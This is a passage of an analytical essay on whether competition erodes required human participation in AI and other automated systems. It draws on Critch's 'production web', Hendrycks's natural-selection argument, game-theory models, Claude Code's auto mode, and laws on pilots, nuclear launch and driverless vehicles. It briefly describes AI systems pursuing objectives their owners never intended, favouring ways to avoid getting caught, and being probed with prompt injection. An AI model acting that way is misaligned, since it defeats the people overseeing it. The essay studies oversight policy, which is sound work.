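Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. A system that can choose what data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run should learn more than one that can't. An agent can also behave exactly like a tool by answering and then stopping, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

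This argument is weaker against required participation. A system can decide what to read and how long to think, and still need a clerk's key to send money. The comparison with tools also holds only if the extra actions serve the owner. If the system pursues a goal the owner never intended, a wider choice of actions makes it more dangerous.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of advanced AI, similarly says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

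### The production web and natural selection

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how this pressure might work across an economy. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They replace their remaining workers on generous terms and sell goods very cheaply, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive and machines don't.

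Critch then changes the details. In one version companies automate engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person hurries to rejoin them.

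If Critch is right, persuading one company to keep its people achieves little, because competitors will take its customers. One country may not be able to do much either. In the version with automated banks, countries with looser rules attract the production web's companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose economic importance.

The story is a thought experiment, and its ending is harder to believe than its beginning. AI systems that served their company's shareholders would presumably warn them before the drinking water ran out. A few large governments also control much of the world economy and would have strong reasons to step in. Critch describes the systems' true objectives as opaque products of training, so the disaster seems to depend partly on those objectives differing somewhat from the owners'. But the earlier stage, in which companies stop needing people for everyday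 decisions, could happen even if the systems did exactly what their owners asked.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so AI agents could meet all three if some ask for approval and others don't, developers carry that setting over from one version to the next, and buyers prefer the agents that don't ask.

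The conditions establish that selection will occur, but not how quickly. Suppose systems that need people start with 90% of a market, and systems that don't need them grow faster by a constant percentage each year.

| Yearly growth advantage of systems without people (illustrative) | Time until they have half the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 221 years |
| 10% | 23 years |
| 50% | 5.4 years |

A small advantage would leave plenty of time for laws or customs to change. But companies also copy successful rivals, so competition could take effect much faster than the table suggests.

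Hendrycks expects people to check AI outputs carefully at first, then remove oversight for efficiency after months or years in which nothing needs correcting. Such a record is a reason to check less, but it is little evidence about very rare failures, as the example of the office waiting for a one-in-ten-million disaster illustrates.

He also expects selection to favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He often counts a system as selfish if it takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed. This makes part of his conclusion true almost by definition, since automated systems spread by doing people's jobs. His more worrying prediction is that systems with weaker constraints will do better, because a system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught.

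That prediction depends on what buyers and courts reward. Hendrycks acknowledges some economic incentives for safety, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. As evidence, he cites the move from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks, which are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about human approval, which an owner can restore much more easily than transparency.

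### A game between two firms

Economists would model the instability argument as a prisoner's dilemma. In this illustrative version, two firms each decide whether to keep a human step. Each pair of numbers gives firm A's profit, then firm B's.

| | B keeps the step | B drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the step | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A drops the step | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps the step, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 7 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. The same is true for B, so each does better by dropping the step whatever the other does. Both drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. The loss comes from harm they share, such as accidents that make customers distrust the whole industry.

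A penalty can reverse this. If a firm expects to pay more than 3 for dropping the step, it earns less than 10 by dropping it alone and less than 5 by dropping it alongside a rival, so keeping it is better in both cases. A fine of 10 achieves this only if the chance of detection exceeds 30%. If the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, each firm would drop the step if the other kept it, and keep it if the other dropped it. One firm would then bear the cost of the step while the other profited.

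Now suppose both firms earn 11 when both drop the step, perhaps because the human check never prevented much harm. Each firm still does better by dropping it whatever the other does, so both drop it, as before. But now they end up better off, and a rule that made them keep the step would cost each of them 1. Supporters and critics of required participation therefore disagree partly about the payoff when both firms drop the step, which observers can't infer just from seeing firms drop it.

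Even a payoff of 11 includes only a firm's own gain. If people outside the two firms lost 6 when both dropped the step, the total gain to everyone would fall from 20 to 16, even though both firms would be better off. But in the original game, the firms should welcome a rule that binds them both. A firm that asks for regulation may therefore be trying to escape a dilemma, though it may also hope that the rule will burden its rivals more.

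Firms are harder to stop from dropping the step when keeping it alone means a heavy loss. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, describes military leaders who might accept a 10% chance of human extinction over a 99% chance of losing a war. For a similar case, suppose the player who keeps the step alone gets −20 instead of 5. An expected penalty of 5 would still be enough if each side trusted the other to keep the step. Without that trust, the penalty would have to exceed 27. Rivals in this position may need reassurance about each other more than a larger penalty.

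### How Claude Code came to stop asking

Much of the predicted change has already happened in software agents. In March 2026 auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, was optional on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, the following month. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

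*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's automated reviewer leaves few decisions to people. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted area where it needs no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt someone. The automated reviewer approves 713 and rejects 7. The agent finds a safer method in 4 of the rejected cases, so only 3 reach a person. The paper reports about 200 times fewer stops for human approval across real sessions.

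Many users loosened permission checks without waiting for the companies to change the default. A quarter of sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

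Dropping the prompts may also increase output. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The 25% figure may overstate the benefit, since the most productive programmers may have switched first.

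Supporters of the instability argument can fairly cite this history. A human step that the product had required by default became optional within months, two leading companies released replacements for it about a month apart, and customers who dropped the step reported producing more. But this doesn't show that either company followed the other. Both were responding to users who hated being interrupted, and they might have replaced the prompts even without competition.

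Critics of required participation can cite the same history. In Anthropic's detection experiment, people added almost nothing to the automated check, so abandoning their approval reduced safety very little. On that evidence, the outcome when both firms drop the prompt looks more like the game with 11 in the last cell than the one with 7. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that frequent prompts make things worse by driving users to turn off all the restrictions. The history of Claude Code therefore shows that a weak human step disappears quickly, but it can't settle whether a valuable one would.

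A little evidence from Anthropic's customers suggests that people keep checking an AI's work where a mistake would embarrass them or be hard to undo, even when they could stop. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who leaves agents working overnight but reviews each comment before Claude sends it to another team. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every action when he works on live systems, because he is still responsible for what happens. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails and messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to advertise its product, so they may not be typical.

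Competition has also given the companies a reason to improve the automated check. Anthropic paid a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, to try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using its equivalent. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Anthropic published the comparison, so it evidently thinks safety attracts customers, even when that safety comes from a machine rather than from human oversight. Hendrycks's account allows for safety as a selling point but gives it little weight.

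### Whether AI companies keep their researchers necessary

Competition may be most intense in AI research, because a company that automates some of its research could use the results to automate more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person. If each copy had to wait an hour for someone to approve its next experiment, it would lose the equivalent of 100 hours of human work.

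In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The figure is uncertain because the company used its own models to make the ratings. It also does not show whether the work would stop without people.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Setting priorities is a stage reserved for people, but an owner can easily hand it over to a machine.

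People could be necessary to this research because the machines can't yet do it without them, or because the companies have chosen to keep them necessary. OpenAI's evidence mostly suggests the first. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the need for intervention should shrink, and OpenAI's statement about priorities doesn't commit it to keeping people in charge of them.

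Anthropic's rules for changing Claude Code are closer to deliberate interdependence. A program sorts each proposed change by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese trade-press summary of a post Anthropic published on 15 October 2026. Low-risk changes, such as new documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two people's. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

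The team says it aims to use as little human time as it can without causing more failures. It wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. Claude writes about 90% of the code. Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, and the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If these figures are right, the team cut back human review without an obvious loss of quality. But it also improved its automated checks during that time, and it may have been making smaller or easier changes.

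The team says that code review is also meant to spread understanding of the code among colleagues. The team's two main safeguards, the rates of reversed changes and of incidents, don't measure this understanding. Both rates could stay low for a long time while team members understood less and less of the product. The rules therefore keep people necessary as long as they catch errors, but do much less to protect the other benefits that advocates of deliberate interdependence hope for.

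### Promises to pause and calls for a common pace

AI companies have also found it hard to promise to slow down alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more powerful models. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

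This is roughly what the two-firm game predicts. A company that is far ahead can afford to pause, while one in a close race expects pausing to cut its profit from 10 units to 5. But if every company adopted the same policy, nobody would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic might reply that a pause achieves little if less careful companies take the lead. That concern is reasonable, but every competitor can make the same argument.

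To ease competitive pressure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026).

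It makes sense that they would act alone on evaluators but not on pace, because letting evaluators in burdens a company much less than slowing down does. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw less need for the industry to coordinate. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that competition doesn't rule out every voluntary delay, but delaying one product for a while is a much smaller burden than permanently keeping a step that slows all of a company's work.

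If companies agreed to a common pace of research, each would gain less by removing the people who slow it down. The agreement would not by itself keep people necessary, since companies could still automate all of their research slowly.

### What could hold the human step in place

Liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes without anyone having to inspect its procedures. It works best when victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can afford to pay. A company worth €50 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cost €100 million or €1 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Liability protects a step that requires a person only if that step prevents harm. A firm that had to pay for every dangerous command would replace an approval prompt with a better automated check and gain nothing from preserving its workers' leverage.

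A rule requiring participation can protect those other benefits, but someone has to verify that people are taking part. The 30% chance of detection in the game is the chance of discovering that a firm has removed the step. A firm could instead keep a clerk who approves everything, and its logs would look perfect. Planting errors for the clerk to catch would expose this. Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to notice that approval has become a formality than regulators who only read its records, provided the company can't choose or dismiss the evaluators at will.

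Customers can also pay for human participation. In the game, a firm that earned more than 3 extra for keeping the step would keep it whatever its rival did. The engineers who check Claude's actions on live systems bear much of the risk, so their employers may well pay for tools that let them check. Buyers have much less reason to pay when the benefit goes to strangers, and they can't reward a human check if they can't distinguish it from approval without review.

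If customers won't pay for a step that requires a person, competing firms can agree to keep it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends human oversight of important decisions and stresses that companies and countries need to coordinate to maintain it under competition. Competition law may limit such agreements, since a joint promise to move slowly can resemble a cartel. Governments may therefore have to approve or impose them.

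Two firms can sometimes keep an agreement without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each keeps the human step as long as the other does, and drops it permanently after a breach. A firm that breaks the agreement earns 3 more in the first year than if it had kept it, and 3 less in every later year. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the firm values a given profit next year at more than half of the same profit this year. Slower detection makes the agreement harder to keep. If the rival takes two years to notice a breach, the threshold rises from half to about 71%.

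For the threat of retaliation to deter a breach, the injured firm must also still be able to compete. In AI research, a company might expect two years of faster progress to put it permanently ahead, so it would have little to fear from a rival that dropped the human step afterwards. Under an agreement between such companies, evaluators would have to detect a breach before the lead became decisive, which might give them only a few months.

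## Laws and operating rules that require a person

A law can require every competitor to keep a person at the same step, and some laws have done so for decades. These laws test deliberate interdependence if they stayed in force after machines could work without the person, but that has happened less often than the age of some of them suggests.

### Two pilots in every airliner

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. An airline that flew one of these aircraft with one pilot would risk losing its operating licence. US rules also require at least two pilots on airline flights.

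Some manufacturers and airlines want fewer pilots in the cockpit. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to review whether one pilot could fly a commercial aircraft, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. The version that regulators have studied most closely would keep two pilots on board but let one sleep while the other flies the cruise phase. Airlines now need four pilots on flights longer than a single crew's shift, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, so this change could save them a good deal of money.

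In 2023, EASA began work on rules to let one pilot fly alone while the other slept, provided this was at least as safe as flying with two. The research it commissioned didn't support the change, and EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. The main concerns were detecting that the lone pilot had fallen ill, that pilot's fatigue, the other pilot's grogginess on waking, cross-checking of decisions, and toilet breaks.

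In January 2025 EASA turned its rulemaking towards "smart cockpits", which would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. It also postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the work on smart cockpits as "on hold" as of 31 October 2025.

EASA found that nobody had shown one pilot to be as safe as two, though it did not find that one is less safe. It expects those who want the change to supply the proof. It also wants new cockpit technology to be shown to work first in normal two-pilot flying. This is a cautious way to test an alarm, but it can't show much about how a lone pilot would cope, because a second pilot is always there to help. Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators'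 support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for years. A requirement for a person can therefore last partly because it removes the incentive to develop a replacement.

Pilots have campaigned hard to keep the rule. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, reports the account of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union. After 175 of its pilots met politicians in Washington, 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters defending two-pilot crews. The union also secured wording against spending federal money to advance reduced crews on US airlines. Supporters of reduced crews submitted no proposal at the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, credited the pilots' preparation. The union re-elected him in October 2026 and still lists two-pilot crews among its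 priorities, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved, since EASA's own research pointed the same way. EASA also changed its leader in 2024, and Patrick Ky, who had earlier run it for ten years, openly supported single-pilot flying, according to Digi24.

The union's position goes further than the evidence supports. Francis writes that it will oppose any plan that leaves safety gaps unresolved, but also that it will oppose reduced crews in all forms, even under a plan shown to leave no such gaps.

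The rule requires a second pilot but does not ensure that either pilot is alert. In a survey of 7,200 European pilots, 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). A pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Still, the result gives some support to having two pilots. Suppose each pilot is inattentive 2% of the time. A lone pilot would leave the aircraft unwatched for one minute in 50, while two pilots whose lapses were independent would do so for one minute in 2,500. The real benefit is probably smaller, because pilots who work the same night tend to tire together.

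### Crew members who did not last

A 1950s cockpit had a captain, co-pilot, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator, according to Forbes BiH. Technology has eliminated the last three jobs. American pilots fought to keep a third crew member on new jets, but a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that safety did not justify one. The union accepted the finding, and airlines flew the new Boeing 757 and 767 with two pilots.

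Firemen tended the boilers on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives did not need them for this work, but a 1937 agreement between American railways and the firemen's union kept firemen on many diesels. The union argued that a second person in the cab improved safety by keeping a lookout. In 1963, an arbitration board created by Congress let the railways eliminate most of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service.

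### Human decisions on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's official summary included the same point, Dawn reported. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections or penalties.

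American law goes a little further. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which ETO AGORA reproduces, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle a person has to act, so silence is not consent. But the section only states a policy and leaves the government to check its own compliance.

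Few people openly argue for removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019, however, the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the US might need an automated response because new weapons were shortening the time available to react. Leaders have a personal reason to resist such proposals, because a machine that could launch without them would reduce their power.

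A human decision can still depend almost entirely on machines. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop Section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning may be in much the same position as the clerk who sees only the agent's figure and a button. A person who controls the launch but has no separate source of information may have no good way to know when to refuse.

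For other weapons, the US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. A Senate panel has approved a bill to define it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. A weapon could meet those conditions and still act while its operator did nothing.

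### Safety operators in driverless vehicles

A safety operator sits behind the wheel of a self-driving vehicle and takes over if it makes a mistake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles allows companies to phase out the operator, with separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and commercial service. Companies want to do this because the operator's wages are much of what they hope to save. Waymo carries paying passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

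The department can also reinstate the requirement for a human operator. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise could still test with safety operators. A requirement that depends on performance is easier to justify than a permanent one, but it keeps people necessary only until the machine performs well enough.

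With support from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require human safety operators in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Texas had no such requirement when Aurora began running trucks there without a driver in May 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora maintained that the truck did not need the observer, so the person was present without being a required part of its operation.

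### Article 14 and California's ban on automated dismissals

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. National authorities will enforce the rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

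Article 14 mostly does not make people necessary. A recruitment system can rank a thousand applicants without anyone intervening and still comply. The main exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. After companies complained that the technical standards they needed were late, the EU deferred the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Nobody knows yet whether Article 14 works or how firmly authorities will enforce it.

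California's ban on dismissals decided by AI alone dates from September 2026, so it has no track record yet. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill on workplace algorithms that unions supported and business groups opposed. The ban legally requires a person to decide on a dismissal, but an employer's software could still send the letter without that decision. The ban's effect will depend largely on how much a manager has to do before the decision counts as human.

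European judges have faced a similar question under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the restriction by having an employee pass on the machine's answer.

### The case against oversight mandates

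Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot provide the oversight the rules assume, and that the rules make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) summarise the three kinds of policy he examined, which restrict fully automated decisions, stress that people may use their discretion, or require meaningful human input.

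Suppose a warehouse company's system scores workers and recommends 40 dismissals, and a manager approves them all in 20 minutes, or 30 seconds each. The company can truthfully say that a person approved every dismissal. If a worker complains that the scoring was unfair, the company can cite the manager's approval instead of defending the scores.

The evidence for the first part of Green's argument is good. Besides the experiments with approval prompts described earlier, The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions one at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Legitimation is harder to measure, because it depends on what an organisation would have done without the rule. The reviewer has helped to keep a flawed system in use if the organisation would otherwise have abandoned it, but even a poor reviewer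 may do some good if the organisation would have run the system without one.

The reviewer may also take the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had given her the job of monitoring the automated driving, which people are known to do badly. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded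 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Deliberate interdependence always puts someone in a position to be blamed. If that person also bears part of the legal risk, the owner has less reason to fix the machine.

### Better ways to write the requirement

Lawmakers could test whether overseers succeed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) accept that a person in the loop can provide effective control, but argue that whoever builds the system must make a substantive case that the person does. They criticise the EU AI Act for assuming that oversight works, and say it offers no evidence for this. The warehouse company could add ten workers with excellent records to the manager's list and count how many the manager removes. Aviation already does something similar by requiring airline pilots to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying.

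Green would place the main duty on the institution. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. This would make it harder to blame one employee for failing at an impossible job. But an agency can produce a reassuring report that nobody reads, and evidence gathered before launch may go out of date as the system and its users change.

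A law could also require a person to contribute to the work instead of just signing off on it. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish the two precisely, using a theoretical computer that can pause to consult an outside source, here a person. They call a question to the person "real" only if the answer can lead to at least two different results, not counting an emergency stop. Someone who can only accept or reject a suggested driving route is therefore a trivial monitor. Someone who picks one of several finished routes acts at the endpoint, and someone who keeps answering questions while the machine plans the journey is involved in the work. Chiodo and colleagues find that UK and EU law largely overlooks these differences.

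Their test measures how far a person can shape the result, not how well that person can catch an error. In the strictest invoice design, the clerk works out the amount independently, but her figure can only release or hold the payment. By their definition she is a trivial monitor, like the clerk who clicks, although she is far more likely to notice a wrong amount. A good rule would therefore also cover what information the person uses. California, for example, could count a dismissal as a human decision only if a manager had written down reasons from the worker's record before seeing the machine's recommendation.

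Chiodo and colleagues warn that more human involvement can make it harder to assign responsibility. If a manager and a machine revise a decision together ten times, a court may struggle to determine which of them made the mistake. This is a reason to combine a required human contribution with a duty on the employer, so that a worker can get compensation without having to prove which one was at fault.

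### What makes a requirement last

Four features might help a requirement last: few organisations to watch, breaches that are easy to see, catastrophic stakes, and an organised profession that defends it.

| Requirement | Few actors | Visible breaches | Catastrophic stakes | Organised profession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two airline pilots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Third crew member on new jets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abandoned from the 1980s |
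| Firemen on diesel locomotives | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly gone after about 25 years |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Yes | No | Yes | No | In force |
| Operators in driverless taxis | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Dropped as companies gain permits |
| Operators in heavy trucks in California | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Vetoed twice |
| Oversight under Article 14 | No | No | Sometimes | No | Deferred |
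| Human decision on dismissals in California | No | No | No | Yes | Too new to judge |

These eight cases are a small, nonrandom sample, so they can rule out simple explanations but can't establish one. The requirement for a third crew member had all four advantages and still disappeared, so the four are not sufficient. They are not all necessary either, since the nuclear requirement survives without visible breaches or a union.

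A task force concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely without a third crew member, but EASA's research could not establish that one pilot is as safe as two. Technology has therefore not yet been shown to make the second pilot unnecessary. For the nuclear requirement, no government has shown that a machine would make the decision better than a person, and it is hard to imagine how one could show this. Of the requirements in the table, only the one for firemen clearly continued after its original purpose had gone.

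The firemen also show that an organised profession can keep people in place without proving any safety benefit, and critics of make-work would say that this is all it does. Unions do use safety arguments that regulators' evidence does not support. A flight attendants' union wants US law to require an attendant for every door on widebody aircraft, although a 2022 federal review of nearly 300 evacuations did not find current staffing inadequate, according to View from the Wing's *Flight Attendant Union Pushes Federal Mandate To Add Crew On Widebody Jets*, a blog hostile to the proposal. But organising often fails to keep people in place, as the truck drivers found. It seems to delay a decision and force the other side to produce evidence more than it determines the outcome.

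For advocates who mainly want to preserve human leverage, a profession that can defend its own place is part of the aim. But a profession's success in defending its place doesn't show that its members catch errors. Advocates who want people for that purpose would need to compare results with and without the person.

Most AI oversight resembles Article 14 more than an airliner's cockpit, because thousands of organisations will have to comply, a careless approval looks the same as a careful one, and the reviewers have no union. Lawmakers could recreate some of aviation's advantages by placing the requirement on fewer organisations. For example, a rule could forbid banks to release large payments started by an AI agent until a person at the paying company had independently supplied the amount. Regulators would then have to inspect a few hundred banks instead of every company with an agent, and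 a company could not drop the step unless its bank broke the law.
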